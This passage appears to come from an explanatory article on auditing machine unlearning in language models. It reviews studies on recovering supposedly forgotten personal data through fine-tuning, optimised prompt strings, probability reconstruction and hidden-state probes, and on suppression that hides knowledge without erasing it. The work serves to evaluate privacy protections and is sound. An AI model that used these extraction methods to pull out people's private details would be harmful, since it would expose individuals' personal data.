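Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked the same four models without any attack. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

These figures do not show that the facts were inaccessible in other languages. The study reports no results for the untreated model in these languages, and that model might have leaked just as rarely. The test also counted a reply as a leak only if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A correct answer in Hindi or Japanese script would share almost no words with an English reference answer. If the references were in English, this mismatch alone could explain why the languages closest to English had the most leaks.

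*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) does include the untreated model. Lizzo and Heck used a translated version of the benchmark with 400 questions in the forget set. They removed the facts from several models' weights using material in one language, then tested the models in others. Their criterion was a Forget Quality above 0.1. The table gives their scores for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 as gaps from the reference model.

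| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 0.07 (pass) | 0.13 (fail) |
| Spanish | 0.27 | 0.08 (pass) | 0.16 (fail) |
| Italian | 0.31 | 0.07 (pass) | 0.19 (fail) |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.10 (fail) | 0.08 (pass) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.26 | 0.08 (pass) | 0.09 (fail) |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in English but failed in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck take this as evidence that forgetting depends on the language of the question. The difference looks smaller when the gaps are compared directly. They were 0.07 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, on either side of the pass mark, and both were far below the gaps before unlearning. Unlearning in Hindi gives more convincing evidence, because it removed most of the gap in Hindi but well under half of it in Italian.

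The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Gupta and colleagues counted replies that revealed an answer, while Lizzo and Heck compared probabilities. A model can assign the true answer a higher probability than the alternatives without outputting it, as in the refusal example. Neither study tested a suppressing prompt in other languages, so neither shows whether an English instruction about Berg would still work when someone asks in Hindi.

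### Correct answers that do not come from memory

The attack tests also lacked a reference model trained without the authors, so some of the successful attacks may have been guesses. Gupta and colleagues illustrate hidden knowledge with an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model correctly gave his birthplace as Kuwait City, but his surname makes that easy to guess. In another case, the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. It could not have guessed that sentence or got it from the model that wrote the attacks, which had not been trained on the authors.

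*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* shows that the baseline for guessing can be high. It measured the average probability that a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 gave to the key words in the true answers. This was about 0.95 for the model trained on the authors, but still about 0.40 for models that had never seen them, because the question and the earlier words of an answer often make the next word easy to predict. An unlearned model that gives these words a probability of 0.40 may therefore have nothing left to forget. On one forget set, gradient ascent overshot by lowering the probability to 0.31, below the 0.38 of the reference model that had never seen the authors in that set.

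A question can also contain much of the answer. Suppose the club page gives a fax number that differs from Berg's phone number only in the last digit. A tester who types in the page up to the phone number has supplied six of the seven digits, and the model then has a one in ten chance of guessing the last. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure this overlap roughly as

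cue overlap = length of the longest string shared by question and answer / length of the answer

In this case it is 6/7, or 0.86.

Luo and colleagues collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public web text used to train three models with 560 million to 13 billion weights. They first gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an address or number in the training text and checked whether the model reproduced it. The table gives the results for the largest model.

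| Data | Correct continuations | Share of all attempts | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Most successes therefore came from questions that already contained most of the answer. When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. The phone numbers the models got right also had high overlap, often because the text included a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

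They then gave the models a person's name, sometimes with another detail, and asked for the email address or phone number. The models gave the right email address in at most 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of these addresses ended in @gmail, and most followed a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name. In the few cases where a model gave the right phone number, the question had included the person's email address, which contained the digits.

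When the overlap was strong, the models could also complete addresses and numbers that were not in their training text, so a correct answer to such a question does not prove memorisation. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much personal data models memorise.

Their results do not rule out memorisation in general. The limit on overlap excludes addresses such as anna.berg@gmail.com, which a model could have guessed but may also have memorised. The success rate for email addresses also rose with model size, from 0.23% to 1.08%, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards.

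Luo and colleagues also had the models produce lists of contact details without naming anyone. Of the phone numbers the largest model generated, 2,074 were real, and each may belong to someone. Luo and colleagues consider this share, 0.28%, negligible. The study does not report how many random numbers in the same formats would have matched real ones, so some of these matches could be coincidences.

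Finally, they tried eight methods of membership inference, which use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. Most results were between 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A negative result for Berg's club page would therefore have been very weak evidence that the model had never seen it.

For Berg's number, a tester could control for guesses and cues by asking the same questions with her name replaced by the names of 1,000 invented people. If the model gave her number equally often for every name, the answer would come from the wording of the question or from a general tendency to produce that number. If it gave the number only for Berg, and the question contained none of the digits, memorisation would be by far the best explanation. This control can confirm that a leak comes from memory, but it applies only when some question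 produces the number.

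## Tests that read or retrain the weights

If no question produces Berg's number, an auditor with a copy of the model can still look for it in the weights. If a prompt is suppressing the number, this check takes minutes. The auditor compares the weight file from before the complaint with the current one, for instance by comparing their checksums, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. If the files match, the prompt has removed nothing from the weights.

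If the weight files differ, comparing them doesn't show whether the data were removed. Any further training changes the weights, and so does rounding them to save memory, but neither necessarily removes a particular phone number. To test methods that change the weights, researchers therefore retrain the model, or read its token probabilities or activations, and check whether the supposedly removed data turn up.

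### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. If Berg's number had ended in 4 instead of 7, successful unlearning should have produced the same weights, apart from the chance variation between training runs. With θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the true answer, the condition is

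I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Berg's seven-digit number has about 23 bits of uncertainty. If the weights still reveal the first three digits, as in the earlier example, they hold about 10 of those bits.

Nobody can check this condition directly for a real model, because that would require training many models on different versions of the facts. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a relearning test to estimate whether the information is still in the weights.

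### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Like Ebbinghaus's savings method for people, earlier relearning tests measured how quickly forgotten material came back. The results are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model needs 50 training steps on a number to relearn it, it may have kept a trace of the number or learned it afresh from the training data.

Splitting the facts avoids this. Suppose a developer has tried to remove the phone numbers of 1,000 club members. The auditor sets aside 200 of the numbers, including Berg's, retrains the model on the other 800 and then asks for Berg's. Other people's numbers contain no information about hers, so if the model now gives it, it must already have been in the weights. Unlearning had trained the model to withhold all 1,000 numbers, and the retraining only undid that.

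Deeb and Roger mainly tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other material. In the main results, they included only models whose accuracy on other material had dropped by 5% or less. The score is

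recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Three sets of facts came from pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. They covered the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. For example, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned one would score at least 70.4%. The tests were multiple-choice, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% in this example. Measured from that 25%, an unlearned model scoring 70.4% has regained about 83% of the original's knowledge.

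Real facts are never completely independent, since knowing when a war began helps with guessing when it ended. Deeb and Roger therefore also invented names, gave each a random birth year and fine-tuned the model on them. As a control, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen any of the birth years. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above guessing, but this was the highest of many noisy scores. The retraining had therefore taught the model almost nothing about the birth years it was tested on.

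After RMU, the recovery rate for birthdays was again high. After the other two methods it was below 35%, about what a model without the information would reach if the original answered nearly every question correctly. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough in tests with invented people, whose details a model learned by fine-tuning, than it would be for Berg's number, which the model learned in pretraining.

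They also checked whether the test detects information that is certainly present. They trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays was 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

A low recovery rate does not prove erasure. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring access to 800 numbers might not restore access to Berg's.

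### Whether the tests teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests put information into the model and then count it as recovered. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, although it could not have known any of the answers. The set has ten questions about each author, so some of the gain may have come from related facts about the same person. The wrong options may also have followed patterns the model learned to spot.

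Prompts can carry information too. One attack on unlearned models places a specially optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Storing the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string could contain enough information to produce the attack's result. But this is only an upper limit on what the string contains, and fitting it to fewer than ten questions gives little opportunity to store the answers to the rest.

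Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the test questions and fitted a string to that copy. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a prompt can improve answers without reversing any unlearning.

Feng and colleagues also found that results depend on the form of the answer. With an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% when the model picked a letter from A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer itself. Similarly, retraining restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

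The split fully answers the first objection only where the facts are independent and a control confirms that they are. The birthdays meet both conditions, and RMU clearly failed to remove that information. The sets that gave the 88% figure have no such control, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without text about the 20th century. Some of the recovery on these sets could reflect a general skill in choosing plausible years, though that skill would have to replace nearly all of the model's earlier knowledge of the individual events.

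Re-teaching is also unlikely to explain the whole recovery, given a result from Łucki and colleagues that Feng and colleagues cite. RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on only five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, but they can change how it chooses among the multiple-choice letters.

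The split does not address the second objection. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning the facts but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing the models, so their results do not show how often the models would have written out the recovered facts.

### Three levels of attack on personal data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on the emails and on news articles, and a reference model on the news articles alone. They then used each method to try to remove the personal details, but gave it only some of them, because a developer rarely knows every personal detail in its training text.

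The attacks prompted the models for a person's details, first directly, then with examples in the context, and finally after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table gives the share of details that the models revealed. For the unlearning methods, it covers only the details given to those methods, a fifth of the total. DPO trains a model to prefer another answer, such as an apology for not knowing.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in the context | After fine-tuning |
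|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Reference model | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

All four methods would have passed a test that used only direct questions. After fine-tuning, the models treated with three of the methods output nearly as much of the data as the original model did, or more.

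The reference model also revealed 13.1% after fine-tuning. It may have learned how the company formed its email addresses, or the Enron emails, which are public, may have been in the underlying Llama model's pretraining data. Only the part above 13.1% is therefore evidence that information from the fine-tuning survived. For NPO, that is (56.8 − 13.1) / (60.6 − 13.1), or 92% of the original model's advantage over the reference model. The figure for gradient ascent is 87%, but the comparison is less even because that attack went through the examples ten times instead of three.

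RMU came closest to the reference model, with about 11% of the advantage left. It also did the most damage of the methods in the table. The model's score on questions about the news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4, so the model may have revealed less partly because it answered questions badly in general.

Chen and colleagues traced the weak results to what they call shallow forgetting. They compared activations before and after unlearning and found that most methods had mainly changed the last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged.

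They repeated the test with the birth dates and birthplaces of the fictitious authors in TOFU. After gradient ascent, the model gave none of these facts when asked directly. After fine-tuning, it gave 26.2% of the facts the method had received and 8.8% of the others, compared with 2.1% for the reference model. If the fine-tuning examples came from the first group, re-teaching could explain part of the difference between the groups, and the 8.8% would better measure what had survived.

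### Effects on other people's data

On the Enron data, unlearning affected details outside the unlearning set almost as much as those in it. After one version of gradient ascent, fine-tuning recovered 53.1% of the details outside the set and 53.3% of those in it. Chen and colleagues call this a ripple effect.

Its cause lies in how training changes the weights. The gradient g of a record is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error on that record most. If a step of gradient ascent of size η removes record j, the error on another record i changes by about

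ΔL_i ≈ η × (g_i · g_j)

The model forgets both records if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes the product positive. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the model becomes better at producing the other record. In the experiments with gradient ascent, gradient similarity correlated strongly with how much of an untargeted record the model forgot (r = 0.73). Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference (r = −0.05). In human memory, by contrast, the items at risk of being forgotten are those that compete with the practised items for the same cue.

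Trying to remove some people's data can also expose other people's. Before unlearning, the model revealed 14.5% of the details when asked directly. Two versions of a method that trains the model on randomly reassigned answers raised this to 28.3% and 38.9% for people whose data nobody had asked to remove, and to 30.7% and 40.7% for the people the method was supposed to protect.

The original model had revealed 60.6% of these details after fine-tuning, so most were already in the weights, and the unlearning made them more accessible. Training on questions and answers about contact details, even when the answers were wrong, probably taught the model to answer such questions. If the operator used this method after a complaint from another club member, Berg's number could become easier to obtain, and a test that covers only the person who complained would miss this.

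### Reading the token probabilities

Hu and colleagues studied private data that nobody could guess from general knowledge. They invented 400 people by combining 20 first names with 20 surnames, and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, learned every answer word for word. The researchers then applied five unlearning methods to a few people's details and examined the probabilities the models assigned to tokens that could form the missing data.

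One method trained the model to refuse. The table gives its error on a scale from 0 to 1, first for ordinary answers and then for values the researchers reconstructed from the probabilities.

| Data | Ordinary answers | Reconstructed values |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

An error of 0.03 for the year of birth means the reconstructed years were off by about seven months on average. As in the earlier example of a model trained to refuse, the refusal had moved above the true answer, which still ranked above the other candidate answers.

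Researchers reconstructed about 97% of the individual characters in postcodes that a model had been trained to forget with a form of gradient ascent, even though the model produced only nonsense when asked for them. Training had pushed the probabilities of the true characters so far below chance that it made them identifiable. The forget set contained the postcodes of only five people, but chance could not produce such a result, and the same analysis of a reference model gave only chance results.

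NPO resisted reconstruction better. The researchers could not reconstruct most of the data, but their best candidates for the postcodes were closer to the truth than the best of an equal number of random candidates, so some information had survived. Hu and colleagues also found that settings that made the data harder to recover often damaged the model's other abilities.

In the birthday experiment, retraining brought back few birthdays after two of the unlearning methods, one of which was gradient difference. Yet Hu and colleagues recovered years of birth from models unlearned with gradient difference. The two studies used different models and settings, so they do not contradict each other. But a method that passes the relearning test can still fail when an auditor reads the model's probabilities.

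### Reading the hidden states

A model's activations can contain information that does not affect even its token probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove this for the last step, which turns the final activations, or hidden state, into logits. If a change in the hidden state adds 4 to every logit, the logits 5, 2 and 3 in the earlier example become 9, 6 and 7, but the probabilities stay at 84.4%, 4.2% and 11.4% because they depend only on the differences between logits. A hidden state can vary with the sensitive answer in this way without the output revealing anything about that answer.

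More generally, let S be the sensitive information, Z the next token and C the context. Let μ be the average position of the hidden state along some direction for a given S, and ε a measure of how much movement in that direction changes the differences between logits. Under the theorem's assumptions,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

When ε = 0, the output carries no information about S, however much μ varies. The information in the hidden state depends on the earlier layers, so training can suppress the output without removing anything from those layers. The theorem shows only that this is possible, not that existing methods work this way.

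Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder, called a probe, for each layer of several unlearned models. They trained each probe to produce answers from the layer's activations, using 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the remaining 20%. One benchmark question was about the year of Elton John's stag party, which was 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 and another answered 2000, but the probes on layer 28 gave 2005 for both.

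The pattern was similar for TOFU's fictitious authors, news articles and hazardous biology. Most methods left more recoverable information in the intermediate layers than in the output. RMU had done well in earlier studies whose probes only chose between given options, but probes that generated answers recovered much more information from it.

The probes' scores need to be compared with scores from a reference model, because a probe trained on 320 answers about invented authors can also learn what such answers usually look like. The main comparisons are instead with each model's own output and with the original model. These support the claim that the output understates what the layers contain, but they do not measure how far each method is from erasure.

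A probe can also miss information. Deeb and Roger point out that it reads only what a particular input activates, while the weights may hold more.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed a method that trains the model to resist such probes. They compared it with SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand retraining. Before retraining, both models reproduced almost none of the news text to be forgotten. After retraining on part of that text, the score for word-for-word recall rose to 41.3 with SAM and 26.8 with the new method, compared with 56.3 for the original model. The new method's score is 35% lower than SAM's, although the researchers report a 61% improvement. They also took the retraining examples from the same forget set they used for scoring, so the models may have relearned some of the text during retraining.

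### Anthropic's test of 23 unlearned models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines publicly available models after unlearning meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. It concludes that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to 25% on a test with four options per question, about the score expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

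Feng and colleagues found the opposite after retraining, when the models recovered their accuracy with letters but not with the full text. Neither form of test is reliably stricter, so an auditor needs both.

According to 新智元, the activations suggested that some methods disrupted the model's calculations whenever the text concerned cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output, much as in Takashiro and colleagues' example of the Eiffel Tower. In several models, undoing a small part of the changes returned suppressed answers to first place. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone, because a model without the knowledge could also rank some correct answers first if they sounded the most plausible.

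This result does not show that the other nine models erased the information, because this ranking can also miss an answer that a model still holds. The finding also applies only partly to Berg, because general knowledge of computers helps with cybersecurity questions, but no general knowledge helps with a private phone number. A model could therefore lose her number completely and still do well on a test like this one.

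### What erasure looks like

Researchers also need to run the test on models that certainly lack the information and check that the result is negative, because a test that came out positive for every model would be useless.

The simplest way to produce a model without the data is to filter the data out before training, as for a reference model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters that work on single tokens, which could remove the seven digits and leave the rest of the page. The paper cites seven studies in which unlearning failed after a few steps of further training aimed at undoing it. But filtering would have been too late for Berg, who complained after the model was trained.

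A removable module has some of the advantages of filtering but lets the developer decide later what to remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of neurons to every layer of a model and assigns each group to a subject, such as virology. When the training text concerns virology, the program freezes the general weights and adjusts only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group and the knowledge it holds. With four subjects, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

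In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, deleting a GRAM module removed knowledge of a subject about as well as never training on it. When the model was then trained on a small amount of relevant text, the knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a model trained on filtered data, whereas unlearning after training was easy to undo. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

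These results are preliminary. Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks, and has not used GRAM in its Claude models. The method also needs the training text sorted by subject in advance. A developer could perhaps direct the contact details of all private individuals into one module and delete it before release. Removing only Berg's number would require sorting the text much more finely.

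Deleting one person's data is easier if the developer keeps such facts in a database outside the weights, which the model consults. Deleting Berg's entry then removes the number from that source at once and leaves everyone else's entry alone. This counts as erasure only if the model never memorised the number in its weights. It may have done so if the club page remained in the training text, or if the developer trained it on old conversations in which it had looked the number up.

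An audit would therefore begin by deleting the entry and disconnecting the database. The auditor could then repeat the comparison with invented names, run the split relearning test on the deleted entries, and run both tests on a reference model that had never had access to those entries. If the two models gave the same results, the tests would have found no trace of the number in the weights. The auditor would need to search database backups and stored conversations separately.
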